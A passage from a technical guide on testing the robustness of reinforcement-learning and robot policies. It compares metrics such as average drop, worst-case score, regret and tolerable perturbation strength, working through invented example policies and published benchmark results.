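1. Both tasks start in the same state with the same policy, so the expected first reward is the same.
2. As long as both are in the same state and the policy takes the same action, it is possible to match their random draws so that the next states agree with probability at least 1 − e.
3. After t steps, the probability that the two tasks have separated is therefore at most te.
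4. Before they separate, their rewards are equal. Afterwards, each reward can differ by at most 1, so the expected difference in the next reward is at most te.
5. Adding these differences for t = 0, 1, …, H − 1 gives the limit for the whole episode:

|normal expected return − perturbed expected return| ≤ e × [0 + 1 + … + (H − 1)] = eH(H − 1)/2

With H = 100 and e = 0.001, the expected return changes by at most 4.95 points. If it is normally 90, no perturbation of this size can bring it below 85.05, even if an adversary chooses the change at every step. The 90 is usually an estimate, so a tester should use the lower end of its confidence interval. If the reward also depends on the next state, the change at the final step also affects the return, and the limit becomes eH(H + 1)/2, or 5.05 points.

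The limit grows with the square of the episode length. With 1,000 steps and the same e, it is 499.5 points out of a possible 1,000, which is too loose for most purposes.

If the robot's mass is changed in a deterministic simulator, the guarantee places no useful limit on the change in score, because total variation measures only whether outcomes coincide, not how close they are. Suppose the normal robot's next position is exactly 1.2000 metres and a slightly heavier robot's is 1.1999 metres. Each outcome has probability 1 in its own task and 0 in the other, so the total variation is 1, its maximum. With 100 steps, the formula allows a change of 4,950 points in a score that can't exceed 100.

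A bound based on the distance between states could use the fact that the two positions are only a tenth of a millimetre apart, but it also requires a limit on how quickly small differences grow. A difference that grows by 10% per step becomes almost 14,000 times larger over 100 steps. Legged robots are especially difficult because, as Chen and colleagues note, impacts can cause sudden jumps in the state.

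### Are adversarial tests realistic?

A common objection to searching for worst-case disturbances is that natural disturbances aren't chosen to make the policy fail. A sensor fault, for example, isn't timed to give exactly the wrong reading when the robot is on one leg. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (Korkmaz, 2023) points out that research on adversarial attacks often assumes an adversary who knows the policy in detail and can alter its observations in real time. The objection is strong if the only question is how often a robot will fail in ordinary use. It matters less if someone may deliberately interfere with the robot, or if even a rare failure would be unacceptable.

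Adversaries can also make a task impossible. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an agent crossing a narrow bridge. If the adversary destroys all useful information while the agent is on the bridge, the agent will probably fall off even with the best policy, so a low score isn't evidence of a weakness in the policy.

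A budget based on measured sensor errors helps with both problems, but it limits only the size of each disturbance, not its timing. A small disturbance at the worst moment may still be unrealistic or impossible to overcome. The search by Uesato and colleagues largely avoids the question of realism because every starting condition comes from the usual distribution.

Schott and colleagues address solvability directly by limiting how much of the achievable return an attack may remove. For every state and action, an attack is acceptable only if

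Q(attack) ≥ Q(worst) + α × [Q(normal) − Q(worst)]

Each Q is the expected return of the best policy for that situation, and α is between 0 and 1. If the best expected return is 90 normally and 10 under the strongest attack, then with α = 0.6 a policy adapted to the attack must still be able to reach 10 + 0.6 × 80 = 58. The adversary can therefore disturb the agent heavily on open ground but only slightly on the bridge.

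In experiments on HalfCheetah, policies trained against such attacks with α = 0.6 scored higher at every tested attack strength than policies trained with fixed or uniformly random strengths. The experiments covered only attacks on observations and used three training seeds. Nobody knows the best policy for a complex task, so the method uses a reference policy instead. In the trial with a frozen policy, the reference was that same policy, so the rule excluded the attacks that would have damaged it most. That is suitable for adjusting the strength of an attack, but a robustness test needs a separate reference. A tester can train a new policy under the condition that caused the failure, and if the new policy succeeds, the task was solvable.

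Korkmaz answers the objection about realism differently, arguing that simple, natural changes can do as much harm as an optimised attack. The table shows the share of the possible score that ordinary DQN policies lost in three Atari games.

| Change to the screen | BankHeist | JamesBond | Riverraid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised attack | 98% | 45% | 93% |
| Brightness and contrast | 97% | 91% | 95% |
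| Blur | 98% | 64% | 95% |
| Rotation by less than 2° | 100% | 64% | 94% |
| Shift by one or two pixels | 99% | 87% | 94% |

The attack was optimised to find the smallest change that would alter the policy's action, so it wasn't necessarily the most damaging attack. The results show that a policy can fail without an adversary, but not that natural changes are as bad as the true worst case.

A budget per pixel can also exclude these natural changes. Shifting a picture by one pixel can turn a black pixel white, which far exceeds a budget of 3/255. Korkmaz found that policies trained to resist small pixel changes collapsed under changes in brightness that hardly affected an ordinary policy. There were exceptions, such as blur on BankHeist, which lowered SA-DQN's score by only 0.3% of the possible score, compared with 98% for the ordinary policy. A tester who expects both interference and ordinary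 camera faults has to test for each separately.

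## Choosing between policies when the metrics disagree

When a team chooses between several trained policies, the metrics may favor different ones. Suppose two invented policies for the walking robot are each run five times at the same noise strengths as Policy A. The table gives the mean score at each strength, with the spread in brackets.

| Noise strength | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | Lowest score |
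|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 95 (0.7) | 94 (1.6) | 91 (2.2) | 72 (34.7) | 10 (3.8) | 5 |
| Policy B | 90 (0.7) | 80 (1.4) | 70 (2.9) | 60 (6.0) | 50 (7.6) | 40 |
| Policy C | 45 (0.7) | 45 (1.6) | 44 (1.6) | 43 (2.2) | 40 (2.9) | 36 |

Policy A covers nearly the whole track until the noise reaches a level where its performance drops sharply. Policy B loses 10 points with each increase in noise, and Policy C walks less than half the track with or without noise.

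| Metric | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average drop (smaller is better) | C (2) | B (25) | A (28.25) |
| Mean perturbed score | A (66.75) | B (65) | C (43) |
| Worst score of the sweep | B (40) | C (36) | A (5) |
| Spread at 0.20 (smaller is better) | C (2.9) | A (3.8) | B (7.6) |

Each policy ranks first in at least one row and last in at least one other. C's average drop is small because its baseline score is low and has little room to fall.

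A ranks above B in the first row and below it in the second, although both rows use the same perturbed scores. A's mean perturbed score is 1.75 points higher than B's, but its baseline is 5 points higher, so its average drop is 3.25 points larger. Neither difference is reliable with five runs, because the one early fall at 0.15 gives A's mean perturbed score a standard error of about 4 points. Calculating the average drop with the trapezoidal rule, which gives the last strength half as much weight, also reverses the order on that metric, with a drop of 17.6 for A and 20 for B.

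A has the lowest worst score because it collapses at 0.20. If the sweep had stopped at 0.10, A's worst score would have been 88, the highest of the three. A also has a smaller spread than B at 0.20, because it falls early every time. At 0.15, A has by far the largest spread.

### Why metrics rank the same options differently

People who plan reservoirs and flood defences have the same difficulty. They often work under deep uncertainty, where the parties don't know or can't agree on how likely the possible futures are. McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness Metrics*, trace the disagreements between metrics to three choices: what to compare each score with, which cases to include, and how to combine them. The metrics for a sweep also differ in these three choices.

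| Metric | Compares each score with | Includes | Combines by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average drop | the policy's own baseline | all nonzero strengths | mean |
| Mean perturbed score | nothing | all nonzero strengths | mean |
| Worst score | nothing | one run | nothing to combine |
| Spread | the mean at the same strength | all runs at one strength | standard deviation |

McPhail and colleagues applied a range of metrics to three planning problems and counted how often two metrics put a pair of options in the same order. Overall, how a metric combined the cases mattered most, but the other two choices in defining a metric could also change the result a great deal.

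One problem concerned 19 rules for releasing water from Lake Como in Italy, under 28 climate scenarios. The rules were ranked by their mean over scenarios and by a second metric, which adds up how far a rule falls below its own median in its worse half of scenarios. For irrigation, the two metrics put only 11% of pairs of rules in the same order, so the rules with the best average supply mostly had the largest shortfalls. Like the average drop, the second metric can favor a rule that delivers too little water in every scenario. For flood protection, the two metrics agreed on 92% of pairs of the same rules. Whether two metrics conflict therefore depends on the options as well as on the formulas.

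In another problem, with 72 plans for Adelaide's water supply, the worst case and the mean ranked 41% of pairs the same way. Many plans had a reliability of 0% in their worst scenario, so the worst case couldn't rank them against each other. A perturbation sweep that extends far past the point where every policy's score collapses would produce the same kind of tie.

### Check whether one curve lies above the other

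If one policy outscores another in every scenario, it ranks higher on the mean, the worst case and other metrics that can only improve when a score rises. It can still rank lower on metrics that subtract a policy's own baseline or measure only how widely its scores vary. For example, policy B has a higher mean than policy C at every strength, but C has the smaller average drop and the smaller spread. This contradicts McPhail and colleagues, who also state that an option that is better in every scenario ranks higher whatever the metric.

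A comparison should start with both degradation curves on one plot. If one curve lies above the other throughout, by more than the uncertainty in the means, the tester can usually rule out the lower policy. They should still check the individual runs, because a policy with a high mean can have a few very low scores. Suppose B's five scores at a perturbation of 0.20 are 40, 46, 50, 54 and 60, and C's are 36, 39, 40, 41 and 44. Each of B's scores is higher than C's score of the same rank, which statisticians call stochastic dominance. Anyone who prefers higher scores should then choose B, however cautious they are.

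The online shopping tests by Wang and colleagues contain a real pair like B and C. Ordinary training gave a higher mean success rate than training with uniform Gaussian noise, both without perturbation (57.0% against 50.6%) and under all five perturbations in the main comparison. With Gaussian noise in the test, the success rates were 18.7% and 17.9%. But the noise-trained agents kept a larger share of their baseline, 35.3% against 32.9%, so a reader who saw only these shares would think the noise training had helped. The standard deviations over three seeds were 3 and 5 points, so the two success rates under noise may not differ. Wang and colleagues' own method had the highest mean in all six conditions, so the choice of metric hardly matters there.

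The curves of score against noise often cross. In *Statistically Characterizing Robustness and Fidelity of Quantum Controls and Quantum Control Algorithms*, Khalid, Weidner and colleagues (2022) looked for control settings that move a signal along a chain of five quantum spins. They ranked the 100 best settings from each of four algorithms, one of which used reinforcement learning, by fidelity, which measures on a scale from 0 to 1 how closely the final state matches the target. Adding noise changed the ranking. For one algorithm, the settings ranked 6, 8, 9 and 11 to 13 deteriorated much faster than those ranked 24 to 33, so choosing by the noise-free score would have favoured the more fragile settings.

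### When the curves cross

With C eliminated, the choice is between A and B. A's mean is higher than B's by 5, 14, 21 and 12 points at the first four strengths and lower by 40 at 0.20. Linear interpolation between the tested strengths gives equal means at a noise strength of about 0.16, so the choice depends on how often the noise exceeds that. If the noise were always either 0.10 or 0.20, A would have the higher average as long as 0.20 occurred in less than 34% of episodes.

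If the four noise levels occur 70%, 20%, 9% and 1% of the time, from mildest to strongest, as in the weighted average drop, the expected scores are 90.6 for A and 75.9 for B, so A leads by 14.7 points per episode. These scores reflect a fall only as lost distance, but a fall may also break the robot or injure someone.

To include this, the tester can estimate how often each policy falls before 50 metres. A falls that early in one of five runs at 0.15 and in every run at 0.20, or 2.8% of episodes at these frequencies. B falls that early in two of five runs at 0.20, or 0.4% of episodes, assuming it never does so at the lower strengths. The difference is 2.4 percentage points, so the two policies break even if an early fall is considered as bad as losing 14.7/0.024, or about 610, metres of walking. If it is considered worse than that, B is the better choice.

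The 610 figure is rough because A's fall rate at 0.15 comes from one fall in five runs. Over the 95% interval for that rate, 4% to 62%, the break-even penalty ranges from about 1,500 metres down to 240, even with the mean scores held fixed. A team that sets the penalty for a fall at 100 or 5,000 metres can decide now, but one that sets it at 600 needs more runs at 0.15.

If nobody knows how often each strength occurs, the tester can use regret, the difference between a policy's mean and the best mean at the same strength. The largest regret is 40 points for A (at strength 0.20), 21 for B (at 0.10) and 50 for C (at zero). The minimax regret rule is to choose the policy with the smallest maximum regret, which is B. C's weak baseline lowers its average drop but not its regret. However, regret depends on which policies are compared, so adding a fourth could change the order of the first three.

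### Mean minus a multiple of the spread

Flageat and colleagues combine performance and predictability in one number:

L(k) = m(k) − λ × s(k)

The user chooses the multiplier λ. At λ = 0 the formula gives the ordinary mean, and a larger λ puts more weight on predictability. At noise 0.15, the three policies have these values.

| Multiplier λ | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.0 | 60.0 | 43.0 |
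| 0.5 | 54.7 | 57.0 | 41.9 |
| 1 | 37.3 | 54.0 | 40.8 |
| 5 | −101.5 | 30.0 | 32.0 |

A leads up to a multiplier of about 0.42, and B leads from there to about 4.5. This is reasonable for moderate multipliers, because A loses the lead through its one early fall. Above 4.5, however, C ranks above B, even though B's worst run at this strength scored higher than C's best. McPhail and colleagues note this defect in metrics that combine mean and variance, where an improvement in the scores can make the result worse. They add that such metrics treat good and bad deviations alike. If one of B's runs had gone unusually well, the extra spread could have lowered B's rank.

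The multiplier also has no natural size, because it depends on the measure of spread. Flageat and colleagues use the median absolute deviation (MAD) by default. On the simulated Ant with a random starting state, SAC had the highest mean return, 7,269, while R-ES, the evolution strategy that also rewards low variation, had 5,156. A multiplier of 2,000 reversed the order, with SAC scoring 3,646 and R-ES 4,865. But the MADs were only 1.70 and 0.11, so the ranking flips only for someone willing to give up more than about 1,300 points of return to reduce the MAD by one point, which hardly anyone would be. With noisy actions, where SAC's MAD was 119, a multiplier of about 17 is enough to flip the ranking.

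Policy A's early fall at 0.15 doesn't affect the MAD, so using the MAD with λ = 1 would give A a value of 71 instead of 37.3, and A would rank first.

Reporting the mean and the spread alongside the combined value is safer than reporting the combined value alone. Kwakkel, Eker and Pruyt (2016), in *How robust is a robust policy?*, compared five robustness metrics on a plan to make Europe's energy system more sustainable. They found that keeping the mean and the spread separate gave very valuable information about the trade-off between them, and they recommend using several metrics.

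Khalid and colleagues offer an alternative without the defect above. They measure how far each run falls short of a perfect score, instead of the policy's own baseline, and calculate

R_p = [mean of (perfect score − score)^p]^(1/p)

With p = 1, this is the average shortfall. A larger p gives more weight to the worst runs. The walking robot's perfect score is 100. The results over the four nonzero perturbation strengths are as follows.

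| | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | 33.3 | 35.0 | 57.0 |
| p = 2 | 50.0 | 37.0 | 57.1 |

Squaring the shortfalls moves B ahead of A, because A's scores at 0.20 are so low. C stays last, and no value of p can put it ahead of B, since a higher score in any run reduces the shortfall. Khalid and colleagues recommend p = 1, partly because outliers affect it less and the versions agree closely when scores are nearly perfect. Neither reason applies to A, whose scores at 0.20 are far from perfect and whose outlier is a real fall.

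### The largest tolerable strength

A tester can set a requirement and report how much noise a policy withstands before failing it, instead of summarising the scores. The tester starts at zero noise, moves up the sweep, and reports the last strength before the first failure. If a policy fails at some strengths but passes again at higher ones, reporting the highest passing strength would hide the earlier failures.

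| Requirement for the mean score | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 80% of the policy's own baseline | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| At least 80 | 0.10 | 0.05 | none |
| At least 70 | 0.15 | 0.10 | none |
| At least 60 | 0.15 | 0.15 | none |
| At least 50 | 0.15 | 0.20 | none |

The relative requirement has the same problem as the average drop. C keeps 80% of its baseline of 45 metres at every tested strength, but that is only 36 metres. With a fixed requirement of 60 metres, C fails even without noise. The curves of A and B cross, so which one tolerates more noise depends on the fixed requirement. A tolerates more if the robot has to cover 70 metres, and B tolerates more if 50 metres is enough.

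The spacing of the noise levels in the sweep limits the precision of the results. Linear interpolation between the tested levels gives a tolerable noise for 80% of baseline of about 0.14 for A and 0.09 for B. B only just meets the requirement of 60 at 0.15, and with a standard error of 2.7 points, its true mean could well be lower. A stricter test would require the lower confidence limit of the mean to pass, but it would still assess only the mean. A passes at 0.15 even though one run in five ended after 10 metres, so if falls matter, the requirement should limit how often they occur.

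Decision analysts call this kind of measure info-gap. McPhail and colleagues leave it out of their comparison because it measures deviations from one expected future, and under deep uncertainty nobody can name that future. This objection is weaker for a sweep, where strength zero is a real condition. They also object that info-gap assumes all uncertain factors grow at the same rate. This objection applies fully when a tester increases sensor noise and lowers friction together, because the result depends on what reduction in friction the tester treats as equal to a given increase in noise.

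### A guaranteed limit on observation errors

*Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (Kraske, Ho and colleagues, 2026) turns the largest tolerable perturbation strength into a guarantee. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) models a task in which the policy can't see the true state and has to rely on imperfect observations. Its table Z₀ gives the probability of each observation after each action and resulting state. For a rover that inspects sand, one entry might be a 90% chance that rough sand looks rough.

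Let V(Z) be the policy's expected return if the true probabilities are Z, and let Δ be the largest acceptable loss. The largest admissible error is then

δ* = the largest δ such that V(Z₀) − V(Z) ≤ Δ for every Z within δ of Z₀

A table Z is within δ of Z₀ if no probability in it differs by more than δ. Observations that were impossible must stay impossible. The calculation is a search by halving:

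1. Calculate V(Z₀), the return with the assumed probabilities.
2. Find the lowest return for δ = 1. If even that loss is acceptable, the answer is 1.
3. Otherwise, try the midpoint between the largest δ known to pass and the smallest known to fail, and find the lowest return there.
4. Repeat until the two are close enough together, and report the one that passes.

This works because, as with an adversary's budget, the lowest return can never rise as δ grows.

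One version of the problem allows only errors that are fixed for the whole task, like those of a miscalibrated sensor, while a second also allows errors that depend on what has happened so far. Because the second version allows more kinds of error, its δ* can't be larger than the first's, but that δ* is much faster to compute. In a small rover task with an acceptable loss of 10%, δ* was 0.108 for fixed errors and 0.101 for history-dependent ones.

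δ* varies widely between tasks. With history-dependent errors and an acceptable loss of 5%, it was 0.0031 for Tiger, in which the agent listens at two doors to learn which hides a tiger, and 0.1413 for RockSample, in which a rover looks for valuable rocks. In RockSample, no observation error, however large, could reduce this policy's return by more than about 35%.

The closest example to the choice between A and B is a comparison of two policies for checking factory parts. One is designed for a measuring machine that is right 99% of the time, and the other for a machine that is right about 90% of the time. Each passes roughly one faulty part in 100 under its own assumptions, so they perform about equally well when undisturbed. The second policy tolerates far more inaccuracy for most limits on the error rate. Part of this advantage comes from how Kraske and colleagues plot it, because they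 add the tolerated error to the machine's initial inaccuracy, which is 1% for one policy and 10% for the other. But the policies can also differ in how well they handle the same added error. Suppose one policy accepts a part after one good reading from a machine that errs 1% of the time, and another requires two independent good readings from a machine that errs 10% of the time. Both pass 1% of faulty parts. If each machine's error rate rises by 5 percentage points, the first policy passes 6% of them and the second 2.25%.

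Unlike a sweep with random noise, δ* covers every error of the allowed size, including the most harmful, but the method needs a complete model of the task and a policy with finite memory, which rules out most walking robots. It also measures loss from the policy's own undisturbed return, so a policy like C would look excellent. To correct for this, the user can set Δ separately for each policy, as its undisturbed return minus the return the user requires.

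### Allowing rare large losses

A guarantee for every perturbation can be too strict, as Wang and colleagues argue for agents built on language models. They allow a large loss as long as it is rare. A policy is (δ, ε, β)-robust if

P( J(ξ) ≥ J̄ − ε ) ≥ 1 − β

where ξ is a random perturbation of size at most δ, J(ξ) is the policy's expected return under that perturbation, and J̄ is the average of J(ξ) over all such perturbations. In words, the return falls more than ε below its average with probability at most β.

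This example uses ε = 20 and β = 10%, and treats each of Policy A's runs as one perturbation. At noise 0.15 the average is 72, so the limit is 52. One run in five scored below it, and that 20% rate exceeds β. At 0.20 the average is 10 and the limit is −10, and no run can score below that. Policy A therefore meets the definition at 0.20, even though it always falls at that strength. This happens because J̄ is the average *with* perturbation, so the definition describes consistency and is closer to the spread than to the average drop.

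Replacing J̄ with the baseline makes the condition a limit on the drop. A then fails at 0.20, because it would have to score at least 75 in nine runs out of ten. C passes easily. Replacing J̄ − ε with a fixed score, such as 50 metres, excludes C as well. This version is the failure probability from the acceptance tests, and it suits most decisions about whether to use a policy.

### Matching the metric to the decision

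McPhail and colleagues recommend choosing the metric by what the decision-maker needs. A city must not run out of water, so its planners should include severe droughts in their scenarios and count how many of the scenarios have enough supply to meet demand. A bad year matters less to a team with a fixed budget for restoring a stream, so the team can look at the average ecological benefit. The same reasoning applies to the three policies.

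| Situation | Suitable summary | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The noise frequencies are known and a fall costs only the lost distance | Mean score weighted by frequency | A, at the frequencies above |
| The frequencies are unknown and a poor result at any strength is costly | Lowest mean over the range, or largest regret | B |
| The robot has to cover a minimum distance on average | Largest tolerable strength | A for 70 metres, B for 50 |
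| Early falls are unacceptable | Upper bound on the fall rate at the strongest expected noise | Undecided with five runs |
| The arrival point has to be predictable | Spread at the expected strength, among policies that walk far enough | A and B too close to call at 0.10 |
| The team is considering a better sensor | Change in a policy's own mean between the two noise levels | Depends on the policy in use |

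The team should choose a row before it sees the results, for the same reason it fixes the list of strengths in advance. With four rankings available, someone who already favors one of these policies can pick the metric that ranks it first.

The last row is the only case here where the drop is the right metric, because it concerns one policy under two conditions. If a new sensor reduces the noise from 0.15 to 0.10, the mean score rises by 19 points with Policy A, 10 with B and 1 with C. A team that already uses C would gain almost nothing from the sensor and would do better to replace the policy.

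## What a sweep says about conditions that were not tested

Policy A loses only 4 of its 95 metres when the sensor noise is 0.10, and a buyer might conclude that the robot copes well with distribution shift. But the sweep measured one perturbation at four strengths, present from the first step, in a simulator. Getting from there to distribution shift in general takes six separate inferences:

1. to strengths between those tested, such as noise of 0.07
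2. to stronger noise, such as 0.30
3. to other perturbations, such as ice on the track
4. to combinations, such as noisy sensors on ice
5. to changes during the task, such as a sensor that fails halfway along the track
6. to a real robot

### Strengths between and beyond those tested

The true worst-case score can't rise as an adversary's budget grows, so its value at a budget of 0.12 must lie between its values at 0.10 and 0.15. Scores under random noise have no such guarantee, but if the curve is smooth, interpolating between tested levels is usually reasonable. Policy A's mean is 94 at 0.05 and 91 at 0.10, so its mean at 0.07 is unlikely to be far from those values. Between 0.15 and 0.20, the mean drops from 72 to 10, so the sweep hardly narrows down the score at levels in that range.

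Scores are harder to extrapolate to untested strengths when the policy was trained with the perturbation. Schott and colleagues trained HalfCheetah policies against attacks of one constant strength and tested them over a range of strengths. Each policy was robust mainly near its training strength and less so against much weaker or much stronger attacks, so a good score at the training strength is poor evidence even about milder attacks. Policies trained at strengths drawn at random from a range were robust over more of that range. The pattern may not hold for other robots, but testing a few strengths below the training strength is an easy precaution.

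The largest set of results on stronger perturbations is the main comparison in RobustRLlib, in which Chen and colleagues tested 14 robust and six standard algorithms. They scaled the scores so that 0 is roughly a random policy and 100 a strong reference policy. The robust algorithms scored 10.3 points higher on average at the mildest of the four levels, but only 5.1 points higher at the most severe, where both groups scored lower. A tester who stopped at the mildest level would have correctly predicted which group scored higher at the most severe level, but would have expected about twice the actual lead.

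The narrowing could occur even if the robust methods still work, because scores move closer together when many policies are near failure, and one robust method had trained on some of the conditions in the mildest level. An average over 14 methods can also be a poor estimate of any one method's result.

### Other perturbations

Developers usually design a robust training method with one kind of perturbation in mind. Chen and colleagues compared the methods on the Hopper under 22 individual perturbations and concluded that the intended target doesn't reliably predict where a method does best. ATLA-SA-PPO, which trains against an adversary that alters the observations, had the best scores under disturbed observations but also under disturbed actions. DR-SAC, which trains with randomly varied physics, led under changed physics and also under delays. Both methods therefore did lead on their own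 target, and their advantage extended to a perturbation that they were not designed for. Among the methods that learn from recorded data, different methods led under different perturbations. (ATLA-SA-PPO also trained for about five million steps and DR-SAC for one million, so the design of the methods may not explain all of the differences.)

Results for one perturbation are likely to carry over in part to another that affects the policy in the same way. If a sensor reading has a small error n, the policy's action changes by about J × n, where J is how strongly the action depends on that reading. With J = 2, noise of 0.05 in the reading has about the same immediate effect as noise of 0.10 in the motor command, so a policy that tolerates one should tolerate the other reasonably well. A sweep of sensor noise gives much less information about ice, which changes what happens after the command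 reaches the motor.

A policy can handle one perturbation well and another badly. The policy for inserting a battery into a computer mouse kept 0.95 of its normal score under the largest change in gravity, but only 0.33 under the strongest blur. The change in gravity may have been milder, but no sweep of gravity would have revealed the problem with blur.

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tests 17 robot policies that work from camera images and a written instruction on simulated tabletop tasks. The benchmark includes 22 static changes, which are in place before the robot starts, and 20 runtime changes, which happen while it works. One policy, FastWAM, had the second-highest success rate under static changes to the robot itself (87.5%) and the lowest under static changes to the observations (5.2%). Either result alone would have been a poor guide to the other.

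Undisturbed performance isn't a reliable guide either. Without any changes, FastWAM succeeded in 97.8% of episodes and another policy, π0.5, in 93.3%. Under runtime changes, π0.5 led by 73.8% to 70.1%. A gap of 3.7 points over eight tasks might not appear on other tasks, but π0.5 also led under static changes, by 66.7% to 55.9%. Undisturbed performance was more useful for identifying weak policies than for ranking good ones, as the three policies with the lowest undisturbed success rates were also the three lowest under runtime changes.

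An average over several perturbations can also make an improvement look broader than it is. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* describes training π0.5 further on five kinds of perturbation, using eight tasks and ten demonstrations per task. On tasks left out of this training, the average success rate under the same kinds of perturbation rose from 47.9% to 70.1%. About two thirds of that gain came from obstacles in the robot's path, where success rose from 19.8% to 96.3%. With a moved camera, success rose only from 8.1% to 20.8%.

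### Combinations

Suppose the walking robot falls in 5% of episodes with noisy sensors and in 10% on ice. If the combination caused no new failures, the robot would fall only in episodes where one of the two would have been enough to make it fall. At most 15% of episodes could then end in a fall. In general, without interaction,

success under both ≥ 1 − (failure rate under one + failure rate under the other)

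A lower success rate means that the perturbations make each other worse. The table applies this to a pair of static changes in *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, one from its "condition" group and one from its "environment" group.

| Policy | Condition change alone | Environment change alone | Lowest success without interaction | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 69.6% | 94.2% | 63.8% | 12.5% |
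| π0.5 | 70.0% | 92.5% | 62.5% | 12.5% |
| Anchor-Align | 72.5% | 86.7% | 59.2% | 10.0% |
| FastWAM | 80.3% | 91.2% | 71.5% | 9.2% |
| Cosmos Policy | 87.5% | 99.2% | 86.7% | 12.9% |

According to the benchmark paper, a combined score below the weaker single score doesn't by itself prove an interaction, but the gaps here are far too large for separate failures to explain. Oddly, five quite different policies all scored between 9% and 13%. The test had eight tasks, and one success in eight is 12.5%. The policies may have solved one task almost every time and the other seven almost never, perhaps because the combination made those seven impossible. Manual checks had confirmed that 1,648 altered tasks were feasible, but each of those contained only one change. Before treating these results as a weakness of the policies, a tester should confirm that somebody can complete the combined tasks.

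A policy can handle two perturbations well separately and still fail when they are combined. π0.5 succeeded in 94.2% of episodes when the instruction was reworded during the task without a change of meaning, and it also handled a runtime change to the robot's state well. When both changes occurred together, success fell to 17.5%.

Chen and colleagues also tested combinations of disturbances on the Hopper and on a robot arm that pushes an object to a goal. They used their strongest method of each type, ATLA-SA-PPO for learning in the simulator and RORL for learning from recorded data. Both methods fell below half of their undisturbed score, and they scored lower under the combination than under any of its parts. This is limited evidence that the disturbances interact. On the Hopper, delays of one or two control steps alone removed about two thirds of the score, enough to put the combined score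 below half. For the robot arm, the combination included link masses from 0.03 to 32 times normal, which no real arm would encounter. The results show that robust methods have limits, but they don't measure how ordinary disturbances add up.

Testing every combination of perturbations is rarely possible. Ten perturbations at four strengths need 40 conditions if the tester applies them one at a time, and another 720 for all pairs. It makes more sense to test combinations that occur in use. Rain, for example, makes the ground slippery and puts drops on the camera lens.

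### Changes during the task

Most sweeps apply the perturbation from the first step to the last. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* compares static and runtime versions of similar changes, and finds higher scores under the static version in some cases and under the runtime version in others. The figures below are for LingBot-VA, the policy with the highest overall success rate under runtime changes.

| Change | Before the robot starts | While it works |
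|---|---|---|
| The place where the object has to go moves | 56.7% | 29.2% |
| The camera changes | 6.3% | 60.8% |

Both differences have plausible explanations. If the target moves halfway through a run, the policy has to abandon a movement it has already begun, whereas a camera shift at that point leaves the first part of the task unaffected. The paired versions may also differ in size or duration, so timing may not explain the whole difference. A tester who expects sensors to fail in use should therefore include runs in which the failure starts partway through.

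A success rate under a runtime change doesn't explain why the policy failed. One way to find out is to compare success with live camera images to success with the image frozen at the moment of the change. When the target object moved during the task, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 5.4% of episodes with live images and in none with frozen ones, so the new images were of very little use to it. These policies plan a short series of actions, then take a new image and plan again. Taking new images more often doesn't reliably improve success. Averaged over several policies and five kinds of runtime change, success was 21.6% when the robot carried out the whole series before taking a new image, 24.1% when it carried out half and 19.2% when it carried out an eighth.

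Holding the robot still after the change raised the average success rate of four of the five policies tested by 18.9 to 28.1 points, bringing each to within four points of its undisturbed rate. It lowered the rate of the fifth, OpenVLA-OFT, by 15.7 points. Replaying the actions from an undisturbed run lowered the average for all five. The pause may work partly because temporary faults pass while the robot waits. A low score under runtime changes may therefore be fixable with a simple rule outside the policy, but the rule has to be tested with each policy.

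### Recovery when the policy keeps learning

A sweep uses a frozen policy, so it can't measure how well a program would relearn the task after a lasting change. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* proposes a shift adaptation score (SAS) for this. Performance runs from 0 to 1, and the tester chooses a target level and a period after the change over which to measure. With shorter symbols than in the original, the formula is

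SAS = √(F × E) / [1 + T × (1 − G) × (1 − E)]

- **F** is the average performance after the change, moved part of the way towards the average before it.
- **E** is the performance at the end of the period.
- **T** is the time until performance reaches the target again, as a fraction of the period. It is 0 if no recovery was necessary and 1 if performance never reached the target.
- **G** is the gain from the lowest point after the change to the end of the period.

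The score therefore rewards good performance after the change and penalises slow recovery, especially if performance is still low at the end.

The paper applies the score to three learning algorithms that had to find a goal on a 30-by-30 grid. After 250 of 400 episodes, one part of the task changed and the algorithms went on learning. When the obstacles began to move, DQN had average values of F = 0.844, E = 0.912, T = 91/150 and G = 0.252, which give a score of 0.84, close to the published mean of 0.837 over five runs. PPO scored 0.386 after the same change. When the agent's view was shifted by one cell, PPO scored higher than DQN, 0.733 to 0.530. How well an algorithm recovers therefore depends on what changed, as a frozen policy's loss does, though the scores varied widely between runs.

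The formula is flawed because a deeper collapse can improve the score. Suppose performance averages 0.8 before a change and 0.6 afterwards, ends at 0.6 and never reaches a target of 0.9. If it stays at 0.6 after the change, the score is 0.45. If it first falls to 0.1 but then recovers enough to have the same average and end point, the gain G is larger and the score rises to 0.52.

*A Unified Taxonomy* also defines immediate impact as performance in the first episode after a change minus performance in the last episode before it. In the grid experiments, all the values lie between −0.020 and 0.004, even for changes that later did great damage. Performance in these experiments is a moving average over 50 episodes, so a single episode can't alter it by more than 0.02. The raw results of the first few episodes would be more informative. Reporting the parts of the score along with the total, as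 *A Unified Taxonomy* recommends, also lets readers notice a deep collapse.

### What a good score can leave out

Even under the tested conditions, a score measures only part of a policy's behavior. In *Is Success All You Need?*, Higham, Izzo and colleagues (2026) measured how robot arms moved in successful episodes with and without perturbations. One measure was jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, which can wear out a robot. The table shows the effect of changed camera angles on two policies in one set of tasks. The last three columns give the change from undisturbed episodes.

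| Policy | Success with changed camera | Duration | Average jerk | Gripper movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 69.7% | +22.5% | +24.1% | +37.8% |
| VLANeXt | 68.0% | +4.2% | +3.2% | +2.5% |

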